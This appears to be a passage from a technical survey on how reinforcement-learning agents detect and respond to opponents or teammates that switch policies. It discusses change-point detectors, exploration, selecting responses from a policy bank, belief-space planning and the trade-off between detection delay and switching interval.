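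The number of updates per step grows during play, because every step adds another possible run length. After 1,000 steps, the agent has made about 500,000 run-length updates. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their combined probability is below a limit such as 0.0001. The average number of updates per step then stays roughly constant, at about the expected run length. Their tests used rock measurements from a well, stock returns and the dates of mining disasters, and no agent acted on the results.

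### Ravula, Alkoby and Stone: switches as image patterns

Ravula and colleagues object that standard change-point detectors assume the data are stationary between switches. Adams and MacKay, for instance, assume that the observations between two switches are independent draws from one distribution. A teammate's actions don't fit this assumption because they depend on the state. A predator chasing one prey may go left for six steps and then up for four as its path turns a corner. A detector that uses only the actions would report a change at the corner, although the predator never changed its target.

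At each step, their own detector records the probability that each "type", their word for a policy in the bank, gave to the teammate's action, given the state. It treats the records from the last few steps as an image with one row per type and one column per step. As long as the teammate keeps its type, that type's row tends to stay bright. When the teammate switches, the bright line moves to another row.

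A convolutional neural network, which is suited to finding patterns in images, then classifies the grid. It has one output for every ordered pair of old and new types and one for "no change". Six types need 31 outputs, and 20 types would need 381. Ravula and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated samples, spacing the switches so that no grid contained more than one.

The network checks for a switch at the middle of its window, so it can detect one only after half a window of further moves. With a 20-step window, the delay is 10 steps, however obvious the switch is. The agent then restarts its belief from just after the change point, so those 10 moves already count towards identifying the new type.

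The test used the two-predator game with six stationary prey, in which both predators must capture the same prey and neither can let go. The teammate found a shortest path to its target and usually followed it, but with a lot of noise. Its rule gives the next step on the path a weight of 0.9, and a smoothing formula then lowers the probability to about 0.59 in a cell with five available moves. A step provides about 0.85 nats of evidence between two targets that call for different moves, much as in the two-move example, but almost none when the paths start with the same move.

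The delay column below follows from the window length, and the other figures are Ravula and colleagues' results:

| Window | Built-in delay | Detection accuracy | Mean squared error of the estimated switch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10 steps | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 steps | 8 steps | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 steps | 7 steps | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 steps | 5 steps | 22% | 4.2 |

Halving the window shortens the delay by five steps, but the detector is then wrong almost four times out of five. The length of the game limits how long the window can be, because a predator may capture the wrong prey before the detector has recorded enough moves.

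Ravula and colleagues then measured the team's average finishing time over 150 trials. When the teammate switched, the 20-step window gave the fastest finish of the four. With windows of 14 or 10 steps, the team took longer than with an agent that used plain Bayesian updating and never checked for switches. It took longest with Fearnhead and Liu's Bayesian detector. When the teammate never switched, the 20-step window did not measurably slow the team, but the two shortest windows and the Bayesian detector did. The training data may have contributed to these false alarms. All classes appeared equally often, so only about one sample in 31 showed no change, even though no change is by far the most common case during play.

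These results only partly support the network. Ravula and colleagues don't report the Bayesian detector's accuracy or delay, so it is unclear whether it missed switches or detected too many. They also don't report the share of games won, although capturing the wrong prey loses the game.

Their stationarity objection is right about detectors that model raw actions, but it doesn't rule out CUSUM or the Bayesian method in general. Both can use the same input as the network, which is the probability that each policy gives to an action in the current state. Banerjee and colleagues' version of CUSUM conditions on the state in this way. The delay law doesn't need identically distributed data either. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) cites a 1998 result by Lai showing that the law still holds if the average evidence per step settles to a constant. A short hunt may end before that happens,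 for example if the prey all lie in the same direction for the first ten steps. Ravula and colleagues don't specify which models of the teammate they gave the Bayesian detector, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the method is weak or the input was poorly chosen.

### Detectors that have to learn the opponent first

The methods so far assume that the agent already has a model of each policy. MDP-CL and DriftER build their models during play, so they don't need a bank of models in advance, but the opponent has to keep the same policy long enough for them to learn it.

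MDP-CL plays at random for a fixed number of rounds, $w$, and builds a model of the opponent from the results. It computes the best response to that model and plays it while learning a second model from newer rounds. Every $w$ rounds it compares the two models. If they differ by more than a threshold, it discards both and returns to random play. A small $w$ makes the models unreliable, while a large one delays detection of a switch. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, add that the right values of $w$ and the threshold depend heavily on the game and the opponent.

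DriftER learns one model and checks it at every step. It predicts what will happen next, records whether the prediction was right, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the model's error rate. If the upper end of the interval rises for $n$ steps in a row, the agent discards the model and learns a new one. Since a correct prediction lowers the upper end, this happens after $n$ wrong predictions in a row. The 2015 version required a rise in only $m$ of the last $n$ steps.

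Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, give a guarantee for the stricter rule. If the opponent doesn't switch during the learning phase and makes a mistake or explores with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, then setting

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\log \delta}{\log \epsilon}\right)$$

lets DriftER detect the switch with probability $1 - \delta$. The formula matches a simple calculation: an opponent that hasn't switched produces $n$ errors in a row with probability at most $\epsilon^n$, which is below $\delta$ when $n$ is at least $\log \delta / \log \epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.2, as in the two-move example, and a $\delta$ of 0.001, five errors in a row are enough.

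That calculation limits false alarms but not the delay. In the two-move example, five right moves in a row take about 10 steps to appear after a switch to B. In the harder game, A and B differ in only a quarter of the steps, picked at random. The model of A is then wrong in 35% of steps after the switch, and five errors in a row take about 290 steps to appear. By the delay law, CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would need about 40 steps, because it adds up scattered evidence that a rule based on unbroken runs ignores.

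The 2015 experiments used Power TAC, a simulated energy market in which brokers bid for electricity every simulated hour. A rival broker capped its bids at 20 for the first 100 hours and then at 34. Over ten runs, DriftER took 33.2 hours on average to detect the change and MDP-CL took 85.0. DriftER then needed another 25 hours to learn a new model, so it had no good response until about 58 hours after the switch. An agent that already had models of both bidding strategies could have skipped the relearning.

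Faster detection let DriftER trade more energy than MDP-CL (4.4 against 2.9) but did not raise its profit. DriftER earned 253.0 and MDP-CL 261.3, with wide variation between runs. When the rival's bids were noisy, DriftER earned more than its rival (255.9 against 229.0), while MDP-CL earned less than its rival (260.1 against 305.6).

This design requires long stationary periods because the opponent has to keep one policy while the agent learns it, and then long enough for the agent to benefit from its response. If the opponent switches during learning, the model mixes two policies and fits neither. Mridul and colleagues similarly note that frequent switching makes the opponent's strategy look random to methods of this kind.

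### Exploring to reveal a switch

An agent cannot detect some switches, such as the one from Bully to Tit-for-Tat that BPR+ missed, while it plays only its best response. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) calls this effect "shadowing" and proposes "drift exploration", in which the agent keeps trying other moves even after it has learned a good response.

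The simplest form adds random moves to MDP-CL. A more selective form, R-max#, builds on R-max, a learning algorithm that assumes the highest possible reward for any move it has rarely tried in a given state. R-max# makes this assumption again whenever it hasn't updated its estimate for a move in $\tau$ rounds, so the agent goes back to check. A third agent, R-max#CL, combines R-max# with MDP-CL's comparison of models. The table shows average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma, against an opponent that might draw a new strategy in any round:

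| Agent | 2% chance per round | 1% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Told of every switch | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-max#CL | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| MDP-CL with added exploration | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| MDP-CL | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| R-max# | 1.69 | 1.73 |

Exploration clearly helped MDP-CL, but R-max# did no better than MDP-CL without exploration. The timing of rechecks also affects R-max#. In a bargaining game where the seller switched strategy at round 100, R-max# averaged 2.16 when it rechecked moves after 100 rounds and 1.64 when it did so after 60. Plain R-max, which never rechecks, averaged 1.79. R-max# has its own guarantee, which requires the opponent to keep each strategy for at least $2\tau$ steps, and $\tau$ must be long enough to try every move in every state repeatedly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may be too strong to describe practical performance.

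An agent that knows the candidate policies can lose less reward to exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) defines the best policy for detection as the one that reveals a change fastest, which may differ from the one that earns the most reward. Banerjee and colleagues switch between these policies using two thresholds on the evidence for a change. Below the lower threshold, the agent plays its usual response. Between the thresholds, it chooses the actions that best distinguish the old model from the new one, and above the upper threshold it adopts the new response.

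The method was tested on a stock-ordering problem in which the pattern of demand changes. It reduced the extra cost of not knowing the change point by 29% to 43% across six settings, compared with a detector that used only one threshold. The thresholds were tuned for this task, and the demand pattern changed only once.

CUSUM never prompts the agent to investigate a shadowed switch, because it stays at zero while Bully and Tit-for-Tat behave alike. Banerjee and colleagues' experiments used the related Shiryaev and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, which grow even when the moves carry no information, since a switch could have happened unnoticed. Either would eventually cross the lower threshold. The agent would also have to plan at least two rounds ahead, because cooperating now reveals Tit-for-Tat only in the next round. Banerjee and colleagues' rule for choosing informative actions looks only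 one step ahead.

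## Choosing a response from the bank

The agent's choice of response should depend on its belief about the opponent, how much it would lose from each mistake and, in longer games, the position the players have reached.

### Turning a belief into an action

If the agent gives policy A a probability of $p$ in the two-move example, the response to A earns an average of

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

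points per step. At a belief of 0.6 that is 2 points, while the safe response earns 4. The response to A becomes the best choice only once the belief passes 0.7, and the response to B only once it falls below 0.3.

An agent that maximises expected return follows these thresholds. Other rules ignore the payoffs. Kalanther and colleagues cite one earlier method that responds to the most likely policy and another that samples a policy from the belief and responds to it. An agent can also mix its responses by averaging their action probabilities, weighted by the belief, and sampling an action from the result. This produces the same behaviour as sampling a new policy from the belief at every step and responding to it.

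Bayesian policy reuse can use another rule, expected improvement, which favours the response that could improve most on the best current expectation. At a belief of 0.6, that expectation is 4. The response to A would beat it by 6 with probability 0.6, so its expected improvement is 3.6, compared with 2.4 for the response to B and zero for the safe response. This optimism makes sense when the agent can learn about a response only by trying it. In the two-move example, the agent sees the opponent's moves whatever it plays, so optimism only loses it points.

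The table shows the average payoff per step under each rule:

| Rule | Belief in A of 0.6 | Belief of 0.8 | Belief of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Response to the likeliest policy | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Expected improvement | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Sampling or mixing | 0.4 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The choice of rule matters most when the belief is near even, as it often is just after a switch. Suppose the agent uses the forward filter with a hazard rate of 0.05 and sees two right moves after a long run of left ones. Its belief in A for the next step is then 0.44, so responding to the most likely policy means playing the response to B. This earns 6 points more than the safe response if the opponent has switched, but 14 points less if the two moves were noise. On average the safe response is better by 2.8 points, and it lets the agent wait for one more move at little loss.

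This only works if the bank contains a safe response. A bank built by training one best response per opponent policy may not contain one, and an agent without one can get at most 2 points in this game at a belief of 0.6. Kalanther and colleagues note a similar result from earlier work, that the best response to a mixture of opponents can lie outside the set of best responses to each of them.

### Caution when the agent is unsure

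The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 depend on the agent knowing the payoffs and being able to trust its belief. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) introduces GSCU, an agent that needs neither condition. GSCU has a greedy policy that exploits its current estimate of the opponent and a conservative policy that never changes. An adversarial bandit algorithm chooses between them according to the rewards each has earned so far, without assuming that either policy's average reward stays the same.

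GSCU also replaces the two banks. Before play, it learns to describe opponent policies as points in a continuous space and trains a single response that takes such a point as input. During play, it updates a belief over the points, so it never has to decide which stored policy the opponent is using. Fu and colleagues show that GSCU's way of choosing between its greedy and conservative policies has a better theoretical guarantee on regret than always playing either one. The published code for *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* covers Kuhn poker, a miniature version of poker, and a predator-prey game. Fu and colleagues tested GSCU against opponents from training, new opponents, a mixture of the two, and opponents that adapt, and report that it outperformed the best earlier methods.

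Despite the method's name, the bandit responds to rewards rather than to a measure of doubt. This protects the agent when its belief is confident but wrong, but learning from rewards is slow. In the two-move example where the response to A wins or loses 16⅔, the reward has a standard deviation of about 13 per step. An agent playing the right response would need about 20 steps before its average reward was two standard errors above the 4 points of the safe response. With the wrong response, about four steps would be enough to show that the average was below 4. The bandit can therefore detect a serious mistake fairly quickly, but it takes longer to establish that greedy play is worth the risk. If the opponent switches every 20 steps, a threshold on the belief is faster, provided that the models behind the belief are right.

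### Mixing values and mixing actions

Mixing did badly in the table because it averaged the best responses instead of the values of the actions. Suppose the agent in the two-move example can bet on left, bet on right or stay out, with the same payoffs as the three responses. Neither best response ever stays out, so no mixture of the two will. If the agent instead averages the value of each action across the two policies, then at a belief of 0.6 it gets 2 for betting on left, −2 for betting on right and 4 for staying out, so it stays out.

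He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of averaging into a neural network called DRON. The network contains several "experts", each of which estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then playing on. A separate part, the gating network, turns observations of the opponent into a weight $w_i$ for each expert, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted value:

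$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

The weights act as a belief, but DRON has no list of known opponent policies. It learns the experts and the weights together from reward.

The first test was soccer on a six-by-nine grid, where scoring earned 1 point. Before each game, the opponent chose at random whether to play offensively or defensively. DRON averaged 0.675 points per game late in training, compared with 0.616 for an ordinary network that treated the opponent as part of the environment. He and colleagues also trained separate agents against each mode:

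| Agent | Against the offensive mode | Against the defensive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the offensive mode only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained on the defensive mode only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary network, trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON with experts, trained on both | 0.870 | 0.486 |

In these figures, playing the defensive specialist against the offensive mode loses 1.17 points, while the opposite mistake loses only 0.02. An agent with just the two specialists should therefore play the offensive one unless it is at least 98% sure that the opponent is defensive. An agent that responded to the most likely mode would switch to the defensive specialist at 50%.

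Identifying the opponent's mode offers almost no gain in this game. If the two modes are equally common, always playing the offensive specialist, whatever the mode, averages 0.689, slightly more than DRON's 0.678. Always knowing the mode and playing the right specialist would average only 0.701. DRON did clearly learn better than the ordinary network.

The second test was a quiz game, where modelling the opponent could help more. Players hear a question read out and can interrupt with an answer at any point, so the right moment to answer depends on how long the opponent usually waits. The opponents were recorded human players. DRON averaged 1.29 points per question and the ordinary network 0.95. Against players who waited until the last quarter of the question, DRON earned 0.56 while the ordinary network lost 1.01. Training DRON's experts with labels for the opponent's type made no difference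 to its score, so the useful ways to group opponents need not be the ones a designer would choose.

HORIZON mixes action probabilities instead. Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, designed it for Lux AI Season 3, a competition in which two fleets of spaceships play five matches of 100 steps on a partly hidden map. HORIZON has four sub-policies, for aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic play. Its probability of taking action $a$ is

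$$\pi(a) = \sum_{m=1}^{4} q(m)\,\pi_m(a)$$

where $q(m)$ is the belief that the opponent is of type $m$. The belief changes only between matches, so the mixture can't follow a switch within one.

Shih and colleagues removed one component at a time and played 500 five-match episodes with each version. Without the mixture, the agent won 68% of matches instead of 72%, and 72% of episodes instead of 77%. If the runs were independent, the drop in episodes won is less than two standard errors. The mixture also contributed little to adaptation. The win rate rose by 16 percentage points from the first match to the fifth with the mixture and by 14 without it. Removing the agent's memory of earlier matches cut the rise to 7 points. Shih and colleagues did not try playing only the sub-policy for the most likely type, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing sub-policies was better than choosing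 one.

### A selector trained on reward

Kalanther and colleagues made the most direct comparison of selection rules. They trained one selector to identify the opponent and another to earn reward. Both selectors chose from the same nine stored responses and could change their choice at every step.

The game takes place on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles. Two pursuers work as a team. One flies above the buildings and has a wide view. The other moves on the ground and sees less, but only it can capture the evader. The evader tries to reach a destination that the pursuers don't know. The pursuers earn a reward only if they catch the evader, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

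Kalanther and colleagues built both banks using level-k reasoning, in which each policy is a best response to an opponent one level below. The simplest evaders combine the shortest path to the destination with random movement. The first pursuer policy is trained against these evaders, the next evader policy against a pursuer, and so on, up to nine evader levels and nine pursuer responses. The evader's level stays fixed within an episode.

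Two of the selectors were classifiers that estimated the evader's level from the history of play and used the response paired with that level. The offline classifier learned from games in which both sides kept one policy throughout. The on-policy classifier learned from games in which its own estimates had determined the pursuers' responses. The third selector used reinforcement learning to choose responses based on their effect on reward, so it did not need to identify the evader's level.

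The reward-trained selector earned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one, so better training data closed only about two fifths of the gap between the offline classifier and the selector. The better data did improve identification: the on-policy classifier generally became more accurate as an episode went on, whereas the offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps, probably because its own changes of response led to situations missing from its training games.

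#### Why identification was not enough

Kalanther and colleagues give two reasons why the paired response can be the wrong choice. First, as in the two-move example, the response paired with the most likely policy may not have the highest expected payoff. This problem can be worse with nine candidates, because the most likely level may have a probability far below a half, and its paired response may do badly against all the others. Second, a classifier's training treats all wrong guesses alike, although some reduce the payoff much more than others.

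Even when the agent knows the opponent's policy for certain, the response trained against that policy may not be the best choice, because each stored response was trained by playing from the start of an episode. Suppose one response has learned to catch a certain evader by moving early to block a corridor. If the pursuers have spent 30 steps chasing in the wrong direction, they may be in a position that did not occur in that response's training. A response trained against a different evader may handle that position better.

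To test this, Kalanther and colleagues let a classifier choose the responses for the first part of an episode, then revealed the evader's true level and used the response paired with that level for the rest of the episode. Returns fell rapidly as the reveal came later. When it came late enough, this agent did worse than the reward-trained selector, which was never told the level.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reveal comes at the very end, the informed agent is the classifier, which was already known to earn less than the reward-trained selector. Some of the earlier decline must also come from reward lost while the classifier was in use. A cleaner test would start the paired response and the reward-trained selector from the same half-played episodes and compare what each earned from that point.

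Late in an episode, the reward-trained selector chose the response paired with the evader's true level about as often as random selection would, or less often. This may be because paired responses work poorly when adopted midway, but it would also occur if the selector had settled on one or two responses that work fairly well against every evader. Kalanther and colleagues compared the selector with random selection but not with the best single response. On average, each response in their bank won 32% more often against its own evader than the alternatives did, so the bank does contain distinct specialists, and a fixed choice would have sacrificed some performance.

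They also left out the rule of maximising expected return under the belief. It needs a classifier that outputs probabilities and the win rate of every response against every evader, and they had both. This rule would correct for cases where the best response to the most likely policy does not have the highest expected return, but not for responses that perform poorly when adopted midway through play. Testing it would have shown how much of the 11.2% comes from each problem.

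#### What this means for an opponent that switches

When an opponent switches policy during an episode, the agent has to change its response partway through, however quickly it detects the switch. Responses trained only from the start of an episode are poorly prepared for this. They should also be trained from positions that arise under other pairs of policies, including positions where the agent has been playing the wrong response for a while.

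Opponents in the study never switch policy, so training did not reward the selector for detecting a change, and it may have learned to stick with its first good guess. To handle switches, it would have to train with opponents that switch. Its training also assumes a certain mix of evader levels, so a different mix would probably require more training, whereas an agent that maximises expected return can start from a different belief.

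### Checking that a learned selector adapts

A selector trained on reward may not learn to select at all. In *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (2026), Pedersen and Crandall trained neural networks to choose among "expert" algorithms at each step in games where players can gain from both cooperation and competition. They scored each network with cooperative partners and with uncooperative ones, and called the lower score its adaptability. An adaptability near 1 means the network did well with both.

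With epsilon-greedy exploration, a standard method in which the agent usually picks the option that looks best and occasionally a random one, the average adaptability was 0.188. Pedersen and Crandall raised it to 0.418 by training the network first on games with entirely random choices and then on games in which it always picked the option that looked best. A much simpler method, which compares the situation with similar past cases, scored 0.413 with the same training, so the way the selector explored mattered more than the network.

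In one of the games, a hunt on a grid, three hunters can catch a stag together for 20 points each, or one can catch a hare alone for 10. Of the 90 networks trained with epsilon-greedy exploration, 41 always picked an expert that hunts the hare and 49 always picked one that hunts the stag, whatever their partners did. Nearly every network did well with one kind of partner and badly with the other, so average adaptability was only 0.10, even though the average scores were moderate with both uncooperative partners (0.43) and cooperative ones (0.62).

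Average reward over a mix of opponents can hide this failure. Anyone training a selector for a switching opponent should check whether the selector's choices change when the opponent's policy does, and compare the selector's return with that of the best single response. The partners in these tests stayed either cooperative or uncooperative throughout each game, so the tests do not show that even the more adaptable networks can follow a switch.

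### Planning over future beliefs

Maximising expected return at each step ignores how the agent's own moves affect what it learns, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that plans over future beliefs accounts for this effect by considering what it might see after each action and how it would then respond.

Schwartz and Kurniawati, in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, use simulation to choose the agent's actions. The agent stores its belief as a collection of guesses, each containing a possible state of the game, a policy for the other agent and a history of what that agent has seen. Before every move, it draws guesses from the collection and plays each one forward in a simulator. It records the results in a search tree that branches on its actions and on what it would observe, so an action's estimated value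 is higher if it leads to observations that allow better play afterwards.

Schwartz and Kurniawati use a table of how each stored policy scores against every other to guide which actions the search tries first. They give each response a weight that grows with its score. They also considered using only the highest-scoring response to each opponent policy, but identified two flaws. The scores apply from the start of an episode, so the best response may change later, much as Kalanther and colleagues argue. This method also implicitly assumes that the agent will know the opponent's policy after one step. The weighted version was the most robust, and it was the best or tied for best in every game when the agent had enough time to search.

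Schwartz and Kurniawati ran tests on driving, food gathering, pursuit and evasion, and a predator game with two or four hunters. The largest game had about $10^{14}$ states. To separate the benefit of the belief from that of the search, they included an agent that updated its belief but did not search, and another that chose a response before the episode and never changed it. In driving, food gathering and pursuit, the agent that only updated its belief did no better than the one with a fixed response, and sometimes did worse. Updating the belief without search brought a large improvement only in the predator game, where hunters have to match their partners' way of playing.

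With up to 1,000 simulated games per move, or 2,000 in food gathering, the full method matched or beat both. In driving and pursuit, it came close to an agent that was given the opponent's policy from the start and played the best stored response, even though its belief in the true policy never reached certainty on average. In food gathering, it could not distinguish the candidate policies, but it still predicted the other agent's actions well enough to plan with.

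This suggests that paired responses cause trouble partly because the agent follows them without looking ahead. The search can depart from a stored response when that response is poor in the current position. However, it needs a simulator of the game and hundreds of simulated games before each move, whereas a trained selector chooses almost at once. Schwartz and Kurniawati also assume that the other agent keeps its policy for the whole episode. The simulated opponents could switch at the assumed hazard rate, which would let the agent plan for a change, but the experiments don't cover this.

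### Actions that make the opponent reveal itself

Planning over future beliefs gains nothing in the standard two-move example, because the agent sees every move whatever it does. Suppose instead that the safe response means sitting out the step and not seeing the opponent's move. At a belief of 0.6, the agent can sit out for 4 points, or play the response to A for 2 points and see the opponent's move.

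If the agent looks, it sees a left move with probability 0.56, which raises its belief in A to 0.86. If it doesn't see a left move, its belief falls to 0.27. In either case a specialised response is the best choice, and the agent's expected payoff rises from 4 to 6. If the opponent never switches, the agent gives up 2 points to look once and gains 2 on every later step.

When the opponent can switch policy, the information from the look goes out of date. At a hazard rate of 0.05, it is worth about 3.6 points in total, and after five steps it no longer affects the choice of response. At a hazard rate of 0.2, it is worth less than 0.2 points, far less than the agent gives up to look. Probing therefore suits opponents that switch rarely, and the agent has to repeat it as its belief drifts back towards even odds.

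Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea to robots. They look for "critical decision points", states in which people with different goals would act differently. The score of a state is the total disagreement between the candidate goals:

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

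where $\pi_i$ gives the likely actions of a person with goal $i$, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. The robot simulates several turns ahead and picks the action that best combines progress on the task with reaching a revealing state. In the general algorithm as printed, the robot adds this score to a cost and then minimises the sum, which would steer it away from revealing states. Anyone implementing the algorithm should subtract the score instead.

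#### Cooking with an unknown recipe

In one task, a robot and a person take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Many meals share their early steps. The robot does the shared work, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water, leaving the person the steps that reveal the recipe. For example, if the meal could be either oatmeal or a parfait, the person may next fetch salt or sugar. The robot learns the recipe without doing anything that would be useless if its guess were wrong.

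Ghose and colleagues compared this method with three others. One chose actions for the information they were expected to bring, one looked for revealing states but ignored the earlier steps, and one, called Bayesian Delegation, updated its belief from what it saw without trying to influence the person. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if the robot made no mistakes. The table shows the extra steps, averaged over all 30 recipes in simulation and for two single trials with a real robot:

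| Method | Simulation | Smoothie, real robot | Parfait, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues' method | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximising information | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Revealing states, ignoring history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The best method stood out because it gathered information through steps that were probably useful anyway. Probing alone doesn't explain the difference, since two of the three weaker methods also tried to gain information. Maximising information often led the robot to take very specific actions too early, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie.

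A further test tried each of the method's two parts alone. A robot that considered only how many recipes an action would suit predicted the recipe well but wasted steps. One that considered only how much an action would change its belief wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly.

This task is easier than helping someone in a real kitchen because the simulated person made no mistakes and never changed recipe. The robot's model of the recipes also came from 300,000 sample sequences drawn from the same recipe structures that the simulated person followed. In the trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the person's role.

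#### Hide-and-seek with a rival

Ghose and colleagues also tested the method in hide-and-seek, where the other player wants to keep its route secret. A seeker robot knows six to eight routes that the hider might follow but sees the hider only some of the time. If the hider sees the seeker, it makes a fixed evasive move and then returns to its route. So the seeker shows itself to drive the hider towards a point where the routes diverge, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes.

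In four simulated environments, the method caught the hider faster than random exploration or closing the distance. When the seeker closed the distance, the hider often saw it and took evasive action, which made the seeker's estimate of the hider's route less accurate. With real robots and a researcher controlling the hider, the method took 27 steps on average over 30 trials, 24 fewer than closing the distance and 39 fewer than random exploration.

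These are large differences, but the hider's evasion is a fixed reflex that the seeker can exploit. Ghose and colleagues also assume that the other player's goal stays the same, and list goal changes as future work. If the hider switched goals, the seeker would need to drive it to another point where the routes diverge. By then the seeker might be confident in the old route, and because its planner simulates the hider's moves under the most likely goal, it would be steering towards the wrong place.

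## Switching intervals and how quickly adaptation pays

After each switch, a tracking agent plays badly until it detects the new policy, and it can make up the lost reward only while the opponent keeps that policy. Whether tracking is worthwhile therefore depends on the switching interval $T$ as well as the detection delay $D$.

### The share of time spent on the wrong response

Suppose the opponent switches every $T$ steps, the agent takes $D$ steps to notice, and there are no false alarms. The agent then plays the wrong response for $D$ of every $T$ steps, a share of $D/T$. If the right response earns $r$ per step and the wrong one $w$, the average payoff is

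$$r - (r - w)\,\frac{D}{T}$$

A safe response that always earns $s$ is the better choice unless

$$T > \frac{r - w}{r - s}\,D$$

In the two-move example, tracking has an average payoff of $10 - 20D/T$, and it beats the safe response only when the interval $T$ is more than $20/6$, or about 3.3, times the delay $D$. If the agent accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the delay law gives a delay of about 8.3 steps, so the opponent must keep each policy for more than about 28 steps for tracking to be better.

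In other games the factor can be much larger. In the soccer game that He and colleagues used, always playing the offensive specialist earned nearly as much as knowing the opponent's mode, while playing the wrong specialist could turn out very badly. With their payoffs and equally common modes, the switching interval would have to be about 50 times the delay for adaptation to be worthwhile.

The 28 steps also depend on how many false alarms the agent tolerates. The table shows results for the two-move example when a CUSUM test declares a switch after a smaller lead of contrary moves. The delays are slightly shorter than those given earlier for CUSUM because the test has usually accumulated a little evidence for the other policy when the opponent switches.

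| Lead that triggers an alarm | Average delay | Steps between false alarms | Payoff at T = 20 | Payoff at T = 50 | Payoff at T = 200 | Beats the safe response when T exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 30 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 135 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 2,270 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 25 |

With a lead of one, the agent responds to the last move. This response is wrong at least a fifth of the time, but it still beats the safe response when the opponent switches every seven steps. An agent tuned for rare false alarms would lose heavily at that switching rate. The shorter the interval between switches, the less cautious the detector should be.

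These agents always play one of the two specialised responses. An agent that keeps a belief can also play the safe response while it is unsure, so it has no sharp break-even point. If it assumes the correct hazard rate, tracking can't lower its expected payoff below 4, and the benefit shrinks gradually as switches become more frequent, reaching zero at a hazard rate of about 0.25, or one switch every four steps. At higher rates, even an unbroken run of left moves can't raise the agent's belief in A for the next step above the 0.7 it needs to leave the safe response.

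### How the opponent times its switches

Opponents with the same average switching interval can follow different schedules. They may switch at fixed intervals, at random, or in response to the state of play, and an agent can exploit these schedules in different ways.

Random switches produce many short intervals. If the opponent switches with the same small probability at every step and keeps a policy for 28 steps on average, a quarter of its intervals last eight steps or fewer. An agent with a delay of eight steps misses most of the switches that start these short intervals. Missing them does little harm when there are two policies, because the opponent soon returns to the one the agent still assumes. When there are more policies, the opponent is more likely to move to a third, and the agent's response stays wrong.

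When the state of play triggers the switch, the interval may depend on the agent's own behaviour. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, give the example of an advanced opponent that tries to "teach" the agent to play in a way that benefits the opponent, and that has a reason to switch only if the agent refuses. They use this example to argue that switches may be rare, but a trigger can also make them frequent.

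Suppose a rival in the two-move example switches as soon as the agent has played the right response for ten steps. Each interval then lasts $D + 10$ steps. With a delay of $D = 8$ steps, the agent is wrong 44% of the time and earns about 1.1 points per step, less than the safe response would earn. A faster tracker would be right more often, but it would also make the rival switch more often. An agent that recognised the trigger could change its response after the tenth step without waiting for evidence of the switch.

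### Beliefs that include the time since the last switch

The basic forward filter assumes that a switch is equally likely at every step. A semi-Markov belief also tracks how long the opponent has kept its policy. It assigns a probability $\beta(\tau, n)$ to each combination of a policy $\tau$ and the number of steps $n$ for which that policy has been active. Before each update, the agent predicts

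$$\beta^-(\tau, n+1) = \big(1 - H(n)\big)\,\beta(\tau, n)$$

$$\beta^-(\tau, 1) = \sum_{\tau' \neq \tau} P(\tau \mid \tau') \sum_n H(n)\,\beta(\tau', n)$$

$H(n)$ is the probability that the opponent switches after exactly $n$ steps, given that it has kept its policy that long, and $P(\tau \mid \tau')$ is the probability that it then moves from $\tau'$ to $\tau$. The first line applies when the opponent keeps its policy, and the second when it switches. The agent then multiplies each entry by the likelihood of the observed action and normalises. The belief in a policy is the sum of its entries over all values of $n$.

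This is the run-length idea from Bayesian change-point detection, with the addition that the model can describe which policy tends to follow which.

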